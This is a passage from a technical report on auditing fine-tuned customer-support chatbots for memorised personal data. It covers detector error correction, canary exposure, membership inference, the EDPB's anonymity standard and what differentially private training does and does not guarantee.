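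Presidio's users can also see which recogniser produced a result and correct it. A company that finds thousands of false dates can turn off the date type, and one that needs order numbers can add a pattern for them. In the studies above, Presidio's recall for email addresses and Social Security numbers was already so high that a detector that costs more to run could improve it only a little. The case for using a language model, at least on a sample of the replies, is stronger for addresses, sensitive facts and names in informal chats.

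A company needs to measure accuracy on its own dialogues because published figures do not carry over to them. People can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the spans that Presidio flags. Recall takes more work to measure because someone has to find the details that Presidio missed. If one reply in 1,000 contains a personal detail, annotators would have to read about 100,000 replies to find 100 examples.

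It takes less work to insert invented names, addresses and order numbers into typical replies and count how many Presidio finds. The invented details should be as untidy as real ones, with some names in lower case and some order numbers without hyphens. If Presidio found 75 of 100 inserted order numbers, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell whether a new recogniser is needed, and the company can repeat the test after adding one.

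## When does a detected name count as memorised?

If Presidio flags "Patrick Schug" in a support bot's reply, the hit alone does not show where the name came from. The bot may have memorised it during fine-tuning, learned it in the base model's earlier training, copied it from the customer's message or invented it. Even a perfect detector could not tell these cases apart, because the text is the same in each. To get a leakage rate, a company has to filter the hits, run the same test on a control model and correct for the detector's mistakes.

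### From hits to a leakage rate

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the prompts.
2. Sample outputs from the fine-tuned model.
3. Run the detector on the outputs.
4. Remove details that were already in the prompt or in data the bot looked up.
5. Match the remaining details to the training records.
6. Remove strings that many customers share.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on a control model, with the same prompts and settings, and compare the results.

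The meaning of the final rate depends on the prompts used. Ordinary customer questions test how often the bot leaks in normal use, while true prefixes test what someone who already has part of a training record could recover, so a single average over both kinds of prompt would describe neither situation.

A longer prefix makes a model more likely to reproduce a memorised detail, but also more likely to guess it correctly from context. In the experiments of Szep and colleagues, recovery rose sharply as prefixes grew from 25 to 50 tokens and only slightly after that. On their synthetic financial documents, however, the success rate of the base model, which had not been trained on those documents, kept rising up to 100 tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues started each prompt from the student essays just after the previous occurrence of the detail being tested, so that the prefix would not contain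 the answer.

Suppose a customer writes, "I'm Patrick Schug, where is my parcel?" The bot, which has no database access, replies, "Patrick Schug, your tracking number is AGZIM5T6KL. For help, visit www.example.com/help." A detector with an added recogniser for tracking numbers flags three details. Step 4 removes the name, which the customer supplied, and step 6 removes the link, which appears in thousands of dialogues. Only the tracking number remains, and it matches one training record. The company should also note that the number followed the right name, because the pair reveals more than the number alone.

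For step 5, the company should compare hits with the fields of its customer database where it can, rather than search the raw text of the training dialogues. A false hit such as "several days ago" probably occurs somewhere in that text, so a search would appear to confirm it. If the company has a complete list of customers' details, it could search the outputs for them directly, without the detector. It would still need the detector for unlisted details, such as the name of a neighbour who took in a parcel.

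Matching also needs a rule for text that is similar but not identical. On their hospital data, Szep and colleagues accepted names and addresses that were at least 90% similar, compared only the digits of phone numbers, and required email addresses to match exactly. The 90% threshold catches misspelt names, but it can also match the wrong person, because "Anna Schmidt" and "Anna Schmitt" are about 92% similar.

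Step 6 is difficult because a frequent string can still be personal. Lukas and colleagues note that leaking a common, heavily duplicated phrase does not violate European privacy law. But they also describe a non-public address that appears in many records because it circulates within a group of email users. Similarly, a support agent's name could appear in thousands of dialogues and still be personal, so the company should list staff names separately before it discards frequent strings. Common details can also identify someone when combined. Lukas and colleagues cite research in which gender, birth date and postcode together uniquely identified between 63 and 87% of the US population.

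### What the base model already produces

Szep and colleagues ran the true-prefix test on Llama 3.2 1B before and after fine-tuning it on the financial documents. With greedy decoding and exact matching, the two models completed this many details correctly:

| Type | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| Companies | 3,092 | 2,892 |
| Email addresses | 2,176 | 2,695 |
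| Street addresses | 577 | 990 |
| Other | 342 | 295 |
| All | 9,589 | 10,473 |

The fine-tuned model recovered 3,601 names, but the base model recovered 94% as many, so the count alone does not show a severe leak. The number of different names fell from 1,758 to 1,720 after fine-tuning. The dataset also repeats values such as "John Doe", which makes guessing easy. Some prefixes may have already contained the name, since Szep and colleagues describe no step that removes such cases.

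Fine-tuning had a larger effect on email addresses, which rose by 24%, and street addresses, which rose by 72%. Only a control model fine-tuned on other documents of the same kind, as in the half-data comparison, would show how much of the increase comes from memorisation and how much from learning the format.

The difference between two totals can also mislead. The fine-tuned model produced 199 more names, but it could have gained 199 and lost none, or gained 1,199 and lost 1,000. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would show which happened.

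In another of the paper's experiments, Szep and colleagues used the hospital discharge letters and added an instruction telling the model to recover text it had seen during training. They counted any name that appeared in the dataset as a match. The fine-tuned model produced 17,725 different names with this instruction, compared with 1,334 with the plain prefix, and they concluded that the true-prefix test greatly underestimates memorisation. But the base model, a control that could not have seen these private letters, produced 17,282 different names with the same instruction. Nearly all of the increase must therefore have a cause other than memorisation of the letters, most likely that a model told to reproduce text repeats the names in its prompt.

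Sometimes the control produces more hits than the fine-tuned model. On the discharge letters, correct postcodes fell from 775 to 30 after fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues suggest that the base model often guessed plausible values, and that fine-tuning reduced this by shifting the output to a narrower clinical style. The fine-tuned model also more often wrote placeholders instead of personal details, because the researchers had masked those details in the text it was trained to produce. A fall in hits therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised nothing.

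A company can also run a control without a second model by testing the fine-tuned model on customers whose records were not in its training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues score such held-out details alongside those used in training. If the model completes both equally often, its correct completions are lucky guesses rather than signs of memorisation.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

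Suppose a company samples 10,000 outputs and its detector flags 620 of them, or 6.2%. In a set of outputs the company also checked by hand, the detector caught 75% of those that contained personal information and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest.

Let q be the true share of outputs with personal information, R the detector's recall, F its false-alarm rate and p the share it flags. The flagged outputs consist of correct hits and false alarms:

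p = R · q + F · (1 − q)

Solving for q gives

q = (p − F) / (R − F) = (0.062 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) ≈ 0.017

The corrected rate is about 1.7%, or 171 outputs. The detector found roughly 129 of these, and its other 491 flags were false. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' outputs.

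The corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, F. It would be 3.1% if F were 4%, and only 0.3% if F were 6%. Recall matters less here, since lowering it from 75% to 60% raises the corrected rate from 1.7% to 2.2%. If the company had measured F on 1,000 clean outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from zero to about 3.8%, even ignoring uncertainty about recall. With 10,000 clean outputs, it would run from about 0.8% to 2.6%.

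When the detector flags a smaller share of outputs than its false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. Researchers usually replace it with zero, but this raises the average estimate because they leave estimates that are too high unchanged. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) used the formula to correct antibody tests. In its simulations, the estimates were too high when at most 5% of people were truly positive and the test wrongly flagged at least 5% of the others. The example here meets both conditions.

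The correction becomes unstable when a detector barely separates the two kinds of output, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Dividing by R − F multiplies any error in the flagged share. The multiplier is 1.4 for the detector above, but it would be almost 7 if recall were 20% and the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

To calculate a confidence interval, a company can use the method in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew their sample of papers, drew plausible values for the classifier's error rates, and applied the formula. They redrew whole papers because comments on the same paper resemble each other. A company that samples 20 outputs per prompt should likewise redraw whole prompts, together with all 20 of their outputs.

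The correction assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rate on all text. If the fine-tuned model writes more names in lower case than the control model, the detector may miss a larger share of its names, and the company would have to measure recall separately for each model.

The 1.7% also includes details that the bot copied or invented. To estimate memorisation, the company has to apply the correction to the hits that remain after step 6. By then, matching against the customer database has removed nearly all false alarms, so dividing by recall is usually enough. If 40 outputs from the fine-tuned model and four from the control contain a matched detail, the estimate is

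(40 − 4) / (10,000 × 0.75) = 0.48%

This recall should apply to the types of detail the company matched, and no correction can reveal a type the detector always misses.

### What can zero hits rule out?

A test with no hits does not show that the rate is zero. If each output independently has a probability q of containing a leak, and the detector finds a share R of leaks, the chance of seeing no hits in n outputs is

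(1 − R · q)ⁿ

With a perfect detector and 1,000 outputs, the chance of getting zero hits falls to 5% when the true leak rate q is about 0.3%. So if there are no hits, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the detector finds only half of the leaks, this limit doubles to about 0.6%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by n · R, where n is the number of outputs and R is the fraction of leaks the detector finds.

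For a bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, 0.6% would be 600 leaks. To lower the limit to one in 100,000 with the same detector, the company would need about 600,000 outputs without a hit. Those outputs would have to come from many prompts, because we can learn little about other questions from repeated answers to one.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same difficulty with an automated judge looking for errors by transaction agents. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the Rogan–Gladen formula had no signal to correct. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. That conclusion is slightly too pessimistic if the judge's recall is known. With a recall of 20%, zero hits in 1,000 outputs would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 1.5%. However, this calculation needs recall for individual outputs, and the paper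 measured recall over types of error.

Zero flags can also mean the test is broken. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate should wrongly flag about 50 of 1,000 clean outputs. If it flags none, either the rate does not apply to this text or the detector did not run properly.

### Do hints in the prompt explain most recoveries?

Step 4 removes exact copies, but a prompt can still contain most of an answer. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues argue that much of the memorisation reported in earlier studies came from such hints.

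One study tested three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. Their training text is public, so the researchers could check which details the models had seen. From this text, they collected names that appeared with an email address and a phone number, in 32 languages. They measured how much of each detail the prompt gave away, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the length of the longest string that the prompt and the detail share, divided by the length of the detail. For an email address, they scored the parts before and after the @ sign separately and averaged the two scores, weighted by length.

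In the first test, the prompt was the 100 tokens before the detail. The largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap with the prompt was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. For many of the correct phone numbers, the prompt contained a fax number or an extension that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues kept only the email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. The few exceptions included a Belarusian email address that shared nothing with its prompt.

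They then gave the models a person's name, sometimes with one other detail, and asked for that person's email address or phone number. The largest model got 172 email addresses right, or 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign was usually just the person's name.

High overlap alone does not rule out memorisation, since a model could have stored an address that happens to contain its owner's name. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on 16,826 examples the models had not seen in training. At each level of overlap, the models completed unseen details about as often as seen ones. This is the most convincing evidence in the paper, because memorisation cannot explain success on unseen details.

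The evidence is weaker for prompts without a hint. Luo and colleagues asked the models for lists of personal email addresses or phone numbers and generated about 328 million tokens. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. The researchers consider this negligible, with true positive rates below 0.3%, and note that some outputs were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info". But overlap with the prompt cannot explain the 2,074 phone numbers. Some may be chance matches, and counting matches with unseen numbers would show how many.

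Luo and colleagues found their low rates in models trained on a huge collection of web pages, not in fine-tuned models. A company, by contrast, may train several times on the same few thousand dialogues. Fine-tuned models can memorise without hints, as the job applicants' portal numbers and Schwarzschild and colleagues' reference codes showed.

Luo and colleagues' warning about hints still applies, as the 3,402 names from Szep and colleagues' base model show. But the overlap score is a crude filter, because it can give similar scores to an address that is guessable and one that isn't. If the prompt contains only the name John Smith, the address jsmith1@enron.com has an overlap of 0.50. If it contains only the name Tonya, tonya_xibnbj@yahoo.com has an overlap of 0.44. A control model fine-tuned on other people's details would separate the two, because it could learn Enron's address format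 but not Tonya's random letters.

### Canaries and the exposure score

A company can avoid the detector entirely by planting canaries. Das and colleagues inserted the sentence "My ID is 34175" ten times into the data for fine-tuning. They then ranked every possible ID by how probable the model found the sentence containing it. The exposure score turns the rank into bits:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

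Here N is the number of possible secrets. A five-digit secret has 100,000 possible values, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of 16.6 bits. One that ranks 100th has about 10 bits, and one in the middle of the list has 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need.

Exposure reveals partial memorisation that a count of outputs would miss. A canary ranked 100th may never appear in the outputs, but an attacker who can read the probabilities would find it within 100 guesses. Schwarzschild and colleagues' four-digit codes had a median exposure of 13.3 bits when the model had to store them and about 1.2 bits when it could copy them.

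A canary that the model never saw would still have an exposure of at least 3 bits about one time in eight, so a test needs several canaries. Some should appear only once in the training data, because a secret repeated ten times is easier to memorise than an order number from a single dialogue.

Das and colleagues object that exposure depends on assumptions about the other possible canaries, and that these assumptions do not hold in practice. An outsider may not know that the secret is a five-digit number. The objection matters less when a company audits its own model, because the company chose the format.

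Testers can also measure exposure for real details if they supply decoys. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ranked each true value among up to 63 others of the same type, which limits the score to 6 bits. Scores from tests with different numbers of decoys are therefore not comparable. A company running this test should use decoys from outside the training data, because the model may have memorised other customers' details too.

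### The likelihood of known details

Canaries show how the model treats invented secrets. For a real customer's details, the company can measure the probability that the model assigns to the correct completion after the true prefix. This is far more sensitive than counting how often the details appear in sampled outputs. If training raises the probability of a tracking number from one in several quadrillion to one in 100,000, the model has learned a great deal about that number, but 10,000 samples would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

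A high probability doesn't show that a model memorised a name, because some details are easy to predict. Luo and colleagues found that a detail was more likely the more it overlapped with the prompt, and that this pattern was much the same whether or not the model had seen the detail in training. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) accounts for this by dividing a text's probability after its own prefix by its general probability. A common surname then scores low even if the model gives it a high probability.

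Counterfactual memorisation compares many models trained with a record to many trained without it, which takes more computation than calculating this ratio. In the paper's small experiment on real data, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so the ratio accounts for about half of the variation in counterfactual memorisation. That is good enough to pick out records for closer inspection, but a weak basis for declaring any one customer safe.

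### Membership inference

Membership inference is a way to test whether a particular record was in the training data. The tester calculates a score for each record, such as its likelihood, and guesses that records above a threshold were included. Researchers often summarise the result as the AUC, which is the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

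The test can expose a harm that no output count would show. If a debt-advice service fine-tunes a bot on its chats, learning that someone's chat is in the data reveals that they sought debt advice, even if the bot never outputs their name. But the attacker needs the record, or a close copy, to calculate its score.

Luo and colleagues tried eight membership tests on text around email addresses and found average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60. When the threshold was set so that each test wrongly flagged 1% of unseen records, the tests on the largest model correctly identified only 1.3 to 1.7% of training records. But when Ustaomeroglu and colleagues hid 20 secrets among ordinary examples in a small fine-tuning dataset, their scores separated these secrets almost perfectly from unseen ones.

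Some people can be at high risk even when an attack performs poorly on average. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall, but could detect almost perfectly whether some patients were in the training data. These patients were disproportionately from under-represented groups. A company should therefore look at the highest-scoring customers as well as the AUC.

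Whether a name counts as memorised also depends on the score used. One common score compares each token's log-probability with the average log-probability under the model's predictions at that position, then divides the difference by the expected spread. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that this score falls towards zero as the token's probability approaches 1, so a completely memorised detail can look like one that is easy to predict. They recommend using several scores and also testing an untrained model, because small samples can produce some apparent separation by chance.

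### When does European law treat a model as anonymous?

In the European Union, the result of such tests can affect whether a model itself counts as personal data. The standard comes from *Opinion 28/2024*, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted on 17 December 2024 after a request from Ireland's regulator. The EDPB works to ensure that countries apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) consistently.

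According to the opinion, regulators cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case separately. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could directly extract personal data about the people in its training data must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. In assessing both, regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else.

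The company must support its claim with evidence. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, a summary from an association of privacy professionals, describes this as showing that attacks such as model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) fail. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* also mentions membership inference. Under the opinion, other evidence also counts, including steps to limit the personal data used in training.

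A Presidio scan that finds no personal information would be weak evidence under this standard. The first condition explicitly includes probabilistic extraction. Likelihood tests measure this, but a small sample of outputs can easily miss it. The second condition covers accidental leaks as well as attacks, so a company needs results from both ordinary questions and prompts designed to extract data. The summary of the opinion gives no number for "insignificant", and it is unclear whether a regulator would accept an upper limit of 0.3%.

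Subtracting the base model's hits shows only what fine-tuning added, but the legal conditions refer to everyone whose data went into developing the model. Under that wording, a private person's address from the base model's original training could still count.

If a company can show that running its model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to that operation. For a support bot, the benefit is limited, because the GDPR still covers personal data that customers type into new chats. The EDPB's work programme for 2024–2025 included new guidelines on anonymisation, so the standard may have become more detailed since 2024. A company should check those guidelines before relying on the opinion's original wording.

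## What does differentially private training guarantee at a given privacy budget?

Differential privacy (DP) limits in advance how much any one record can affect the result of training. The limit applies to every attack on the finished model, including attacks not yet invented. Leakage tests, by contrast, examine a model after training, and each can miss details that a better attack would recover.

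The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, such as Patrick Schug's dialogue. Training involves random choices, so repeating it on the same data gives a different model each time. Let M(D) be the model that results from training on D, and let S be any set of possible outcomes, such as all models that complete the true prefix with AGZIM5T6KL. In the form used by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, training satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if

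Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every S. In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra allowance, δ. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 2,981 when ε is 8.

The allowance δ covers rare failures, and it has to be very small. Near and Darais (2023) give an extreme example in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's data in full can satisfy the definition if δ is above 1/n. For 5,000 dialogues, 1/n is 0.0002, so a δ of 0.00001 rules this program out, but the same δ would permit it for a million dialogues.

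### One step of DP-SGD

Developers usually achieve DP with an algorithm called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. With 5,000 dialogues and a sampling rate of 1%, one step goes as follows:

1. The program includes each dialogue in the batch with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. This gives about 50 dialogues.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each dialogue. Ordinary training needs only the average.
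3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C). If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.6 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ · C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by 50, the expected batch size, and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

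Clipping matters most for dialogues with unusual content, such as an unpredictable tracking number, because they produce the largest gradients. After clipping, Patrick Schug's dialogue can change the sum of the gradients by at most C, however surprising its contents. If σ is 4, the noise in that direction has a typical size of 4 · C, so an observer could not reliably tell from one step whether the dialogue was in the batch. With LoRA, the program clips the gradients of the small added matrices and adds noise to their sum in the same way.

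### From noise to epsilon

Training repeats this step thousands of times, and each step reveals a little more. A procedure called the accountant calculates the total from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q (the batch size divided by the number of records), the number of steps T and a chosen δ, and returns it as ε. Developers often choose ε first and use the software to find the σ they need.

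Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 1%, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001. Their accountant returns an ε of about 1.26, while an older method returns 9.34. The model is equally private either way, because ε is an upper limit on the privacy loss and the newer proof only tightens that limit.

A rough calculation shows where the limit comes from. Over 10,000 steps, the program uses Patrick Schug's dialogue about 100 times. If the dialogue's clipped gradient pointed the same way every time, it would contribute at most 100 · C in total. The noise is random and partly cancels out, so its typical size in that direction grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 4 · C · √10,000 = 400 · C. The dialogue's largest possible effect is therefore about a quarter of the typical size of the noise.

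That ratio is q · √T / σ. Over a moderate range, ε grows roughly in proportion to it, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles ε and doubling the noise halves it. With the same batch size, noise and number of steps, a company with ten times as many dialogues would have about a tenth of the ε, because each dialogue would enter a tenth as many batches.

The calculation assumes that the program samples each batch independently, as in step 1. Abadi and colleagues note that programs often shuffle the data and split it into batches instead, for efficiency. An ε calculated for independent sampling may not hold for shuffled batches, so a company should check which method its software uses.

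### The bound for one order number

Suppose an order number consists of 12 random digits. A model that never saw the dialogue would produce that particular number with a probability of one in a trillion. If the company trains with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, the probability after training on the dialogue is at most

2,981 × 0.000000000001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.00001

The first term is 2,981 trillionths, or about 3 in a billion. The second term, δ, is more than 3,000 times as large, so it accounts for almost the entire bound of one in 100,000.

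Details that are easier to guess get much less protection. These are the limits for several kinds of detail, again with δ = 0.00001:

| Detail | Probability without the record | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common first name | 5% | 13.6% | 99.97% |
| Birthday (day and month) | 0.27% | 0.75% | 99.97% |
| Four-digit code | 0.01% | 0.028% | 30% |
| 12-digit order number | One in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.001% |

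At ε = 8, multiplying the probabilities for the name and the birthday by 2,981 gives results above 1, which set no limit. The 99.97% limit comes from applying the definition to the opposite outcome, that the model does not produce the detail. Either way, the guarantee barely limits the probability that the model produces a first name that is likely anyway. These figures do not predict how often a real model would leak the detail.

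An attacker can guess whether someone's record was in the training data even more easily than they can guess a name. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, gives an example with ε = 7 in which an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion that a person's record was included could end up more than 99% certain. For the debt-advice service mentioned earlier, the attacker would then be nearly certain that a particular person had asked for help with debt.

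### Why one pair of numbers can mislead

The 0.001% limit on the order number results mostly from how the company states its guarantee. The same training run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and a smaller δ goes with a larger ε. Near and Darais describe one guarantee that corresponds both to ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 and to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. For a 12-digit order number, the first pair gives a limit of 1%, while the second, despite its larger ε, gives a far stronger limit of about 81 in a trillion.

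*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends replacing the pair ε and δ with a single number, μ, which is the distance between the centres of two bell curves with standard deviation 1. Working out whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as working out which curve a single random draw came from. The paper found that this description closely fitted the privacy guarantees of large image classifiers and of the US census.

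If every step uses all the dialogues, ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 1.67. An outcome with probability p₀ without the record then has a probability of at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ)

with the record, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the order number, the limit is about 4 in 100 million, some 250 times lower than the 0.001% above. For membership inference, even the best possible attack would have an AUC of at most about 0.88. That is still poor protection, but it is less alarming than a jump from 10% to 99%, which requires one of the rare outcomes that reveal the most.

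Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, reached a similar conclusion with another variant of DP. They proved that an attacker would struggle to reconstruct a long random secret even at noise levels too low to hide whether a record was in the data. They also trained 10,000 copies of a very simple language model on a random ten-digit number, and the measured leakage came close to their theoretical limit. A GPT-2 model they fine-tuned leaked less than the limit allowed.

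### Why sampling more outputs uses no further budget

After training, the model generates text from its weights, the prompt and new random choices, without consulting the training records again. The text therefore can't reveal more about those records than the weights already do. Under the rule of *post-processing invariance*, defined in the glossary of NIST's final guidelines, the output of a DP procedure stays differentially private however anyone processes it further. The rule covers an attacker who reads token probabilities, copies the weights or fine-tunes the model further on other data.

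More outputs do give a model more chances to produce a number, with or without memorisation. A model that never saw the dialogue would produce a given 12-digit number at least once in a million outputs with a probability of about one in a million. The definition treats "at least once in a million outputs" as a single outcome, so at ε = 8 the limit is

2,981 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.3%

The privacy budget is the same for several outputs as for one, and δ is added only once. The limit on the probability is higher because the probability is already higher when the model is trained without the record.

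Training on the same records again uses more of the privacy budget. If a company trains a new model every month and includes the same dialogue in three of them, each with ε = 8, simple addition gives a total ε of 24. More careful accounting would give a lower total. The guarantee doesn't cover records that a chatbot looks up while it is running.

### What counts as one record?

So far, one record has meant one dialogue, but the company chooses this privacy unit, and the choice can matter more than ε. In language-model research, a record is often a fixed-length stretch of text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of 512 tokens. A long support chat could fill several such sequences, and the stated guarantee would apply to each one separately.

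Suppose the unit is one dialogue, but a customer gives the same order number in two. Let p₀ be the probability that a model trained on neither dialogue produces the number. Adding one dialogue raises the limit to e^ε · p₀ + δ. Adding the other multiplies all of that by e^ε and adds δ again:

e^ε · (e^ε · p₀ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · p₀ + (e^ε + 1) · δ

The first δ has grown by a factor of 2,981. In general, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, training that is (ε, δ)-DP for one record is also DP for k records from the same person, with the weaker parameters

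(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1))

For two dialogues at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, the new δ is about 0.03, so the limit on the order number's probability rises from 0.001% to about 3%. For three dialogues, the new δ is about 89, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Better accounting gives lower figures. In the example where every step uses all the dialogues, μ doubles for two dialogues and triples for three, so the limit on the order number is about 0.01% for two and 2% for three. Chua and colleagues used the general formula in an early version of their study, then switched to a tighter calculation designed for DP-SGD.

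In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used for training, the median sender had written two messages and the average was 13.2, but one sender had written 5,049. A privacy guarantee for each message protects that sender far less than someone who wrote only one.

A company can protect each customer's full set of dialogues in two ways. It can keep at most k dialogues from each customer and add enough noise to cover k records, which discards data from frequent customers. Or it can change DP-SGD to sample customers instead of dialogues at each step. The program averages the gradients from several of a customer's dialogues and clips the average to a length of at most C, which limits the customer's total contribution to the step. The privacy accounting stays the same, with customers in place of dialogues.

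Even then, the company has to recognise which dialogues belong to the same person. OpenDP's *The Local Model* illustrates this problem with taxi trips, where a guarantee for each user account gives little protection to someone who opens a new account for every trip. A shopper who checks out as a guest with different email addresses would also get little protection.

A per-customer privacy guarantee limits how much one customer's dialogues can affect the trained model, but it gives no comparable protection to details that appear in many customers' dialogues, such as a support agent's name.

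### Why a link can survive private training

If all 5,000 dialogues end with the shop's help link, www.example.com/help, a DP-trained bot may well learn to produce it. DP limits how much the trained bot can depend on any one customer's dialogue. Removing one dialogue changes almost nothing here, because a bot trained on the other 4,999 would learn the link too. The training can therefore satisfy DP even if the bot gives the link in every reply.

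In a batch of 50 dialogues, up to 50 clipped gradients push the model towards the link. Over 10,000 steps, their combined push could reach 500,000 · C, compared with typical noise of 400 · C. The push towards the tracking number in one dialogue could reach only 100 · C. Actual gradients are less aligned because they also reflect everything else in the dialogues, but the push towards the link is still far stronger.

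Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must be repeated for a DP-trained model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts that appeared between one and 60 times per pass. With ε = 30, the model learned only the facts that appeared 60 times, and with ε of 13 or less, it learned none. A link that appears in thousands of dialogues is repeated far more than 60 times per pass, unlike most order numbers.

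A model trained with DP could still memorise a home address that a whole family uses in many support chats, for the same reason it could memorise the help link. DP limits only how much the result depends on any one unit, and this limit is the same whether the repeated text is a public web page or a private address.

DP also does not prevent correct guesses that do not depend on any one person's data. Near and Darais imagine statistics showing that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone could then guess that a particular Joe likes them, even if his purchases were never in the data. A bot could likewise guess an employee's email address from the company's usual format.

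DP does not guarantee that a model's outputs will contain no personal information. A DP-trained bot may repeat a name from the customer's question, name a celebrity from the base model's training data or invent a phone number. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP fine-tuning generally increased the share of false statements in generated text, so invented details may become more common. Presidio would flag many of these details, but the flags would not show that the guarantee had failed, because a model trained without the customer's records could produce the same details.

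The guarantee covers only the records used in DP training. If the company uses DP to fine-tune a base model that has already memorised a customer's address from the web, the guarantee does not limit that earlier memorisation. It also does not protect the original transcripts from theft.

### How to read a stated epsilon

A claim such as "trained with ε = 8" is incomplete without δ and the privacy unit. Near and Darais say that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They say the protection is less clear between 1 and 20, the range many real systems use, and that values towards the upper end give meaningful protection in some situations but not always. The final version of the guidelines (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) keeps the warning about large values and the advice to protect whole users by default. NIST says that the revision made the draft's wording more precise,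 but that there is still no simple way to decide how to balance privacy with usefulness.

Some people prefer other protections because ε is hard to choose. Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that this is a mistake and can lead decision-makers to choose unsafe methods. The argument is persuasive to the extent that lacking an ε doesn't make a method less risky, but it doesn't strengthen a weak guarantee. At ε = 8, a company can reasonably cite the bound for a long random order number that appears once, but not for a first name.

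Stated budgets also often leave out the privacy loss from tuning. Developers usually try several learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps, then keep the combination that works best. If they do this on customers' dialogues, every trial uses some of the budget, including those they discard, because one customer's data could affect which combination is chosen. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports trying 60 combinations for each of its Llama 2 settings and, following earlier studies, does not count the extra privacy loss. Adding up 60 runs at ε = 8 would give a meaningless total of 480. More careful methods give a much smaller total, but it is still higher than 8. A company can avoid the problem by tuning on invented dialogues, such as those in CustomerSim, and using the real ones only for the final run.

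The choice of hyperparameters can also change how much a model memorises without changing its ε. Hu and colleagues found large differences in memorisation between models with the same ε and δ but different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps. If a company tests one model at ε = 8 and finds little leakage, it therefore can't assume that a model trained with other settings will leak as little, even at a lower ε.

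## How much leakage remains after differentially private training?

DP training usually reduces measured leakage a great deal, but most experiments still find some afterwards. The remaining leakage can include details the model memorised during fine-tuning, details it guessed and details the base model had already learned. Few experiments include a control model that could be used to tell these apart.

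### The 3% that remained in GPT-2

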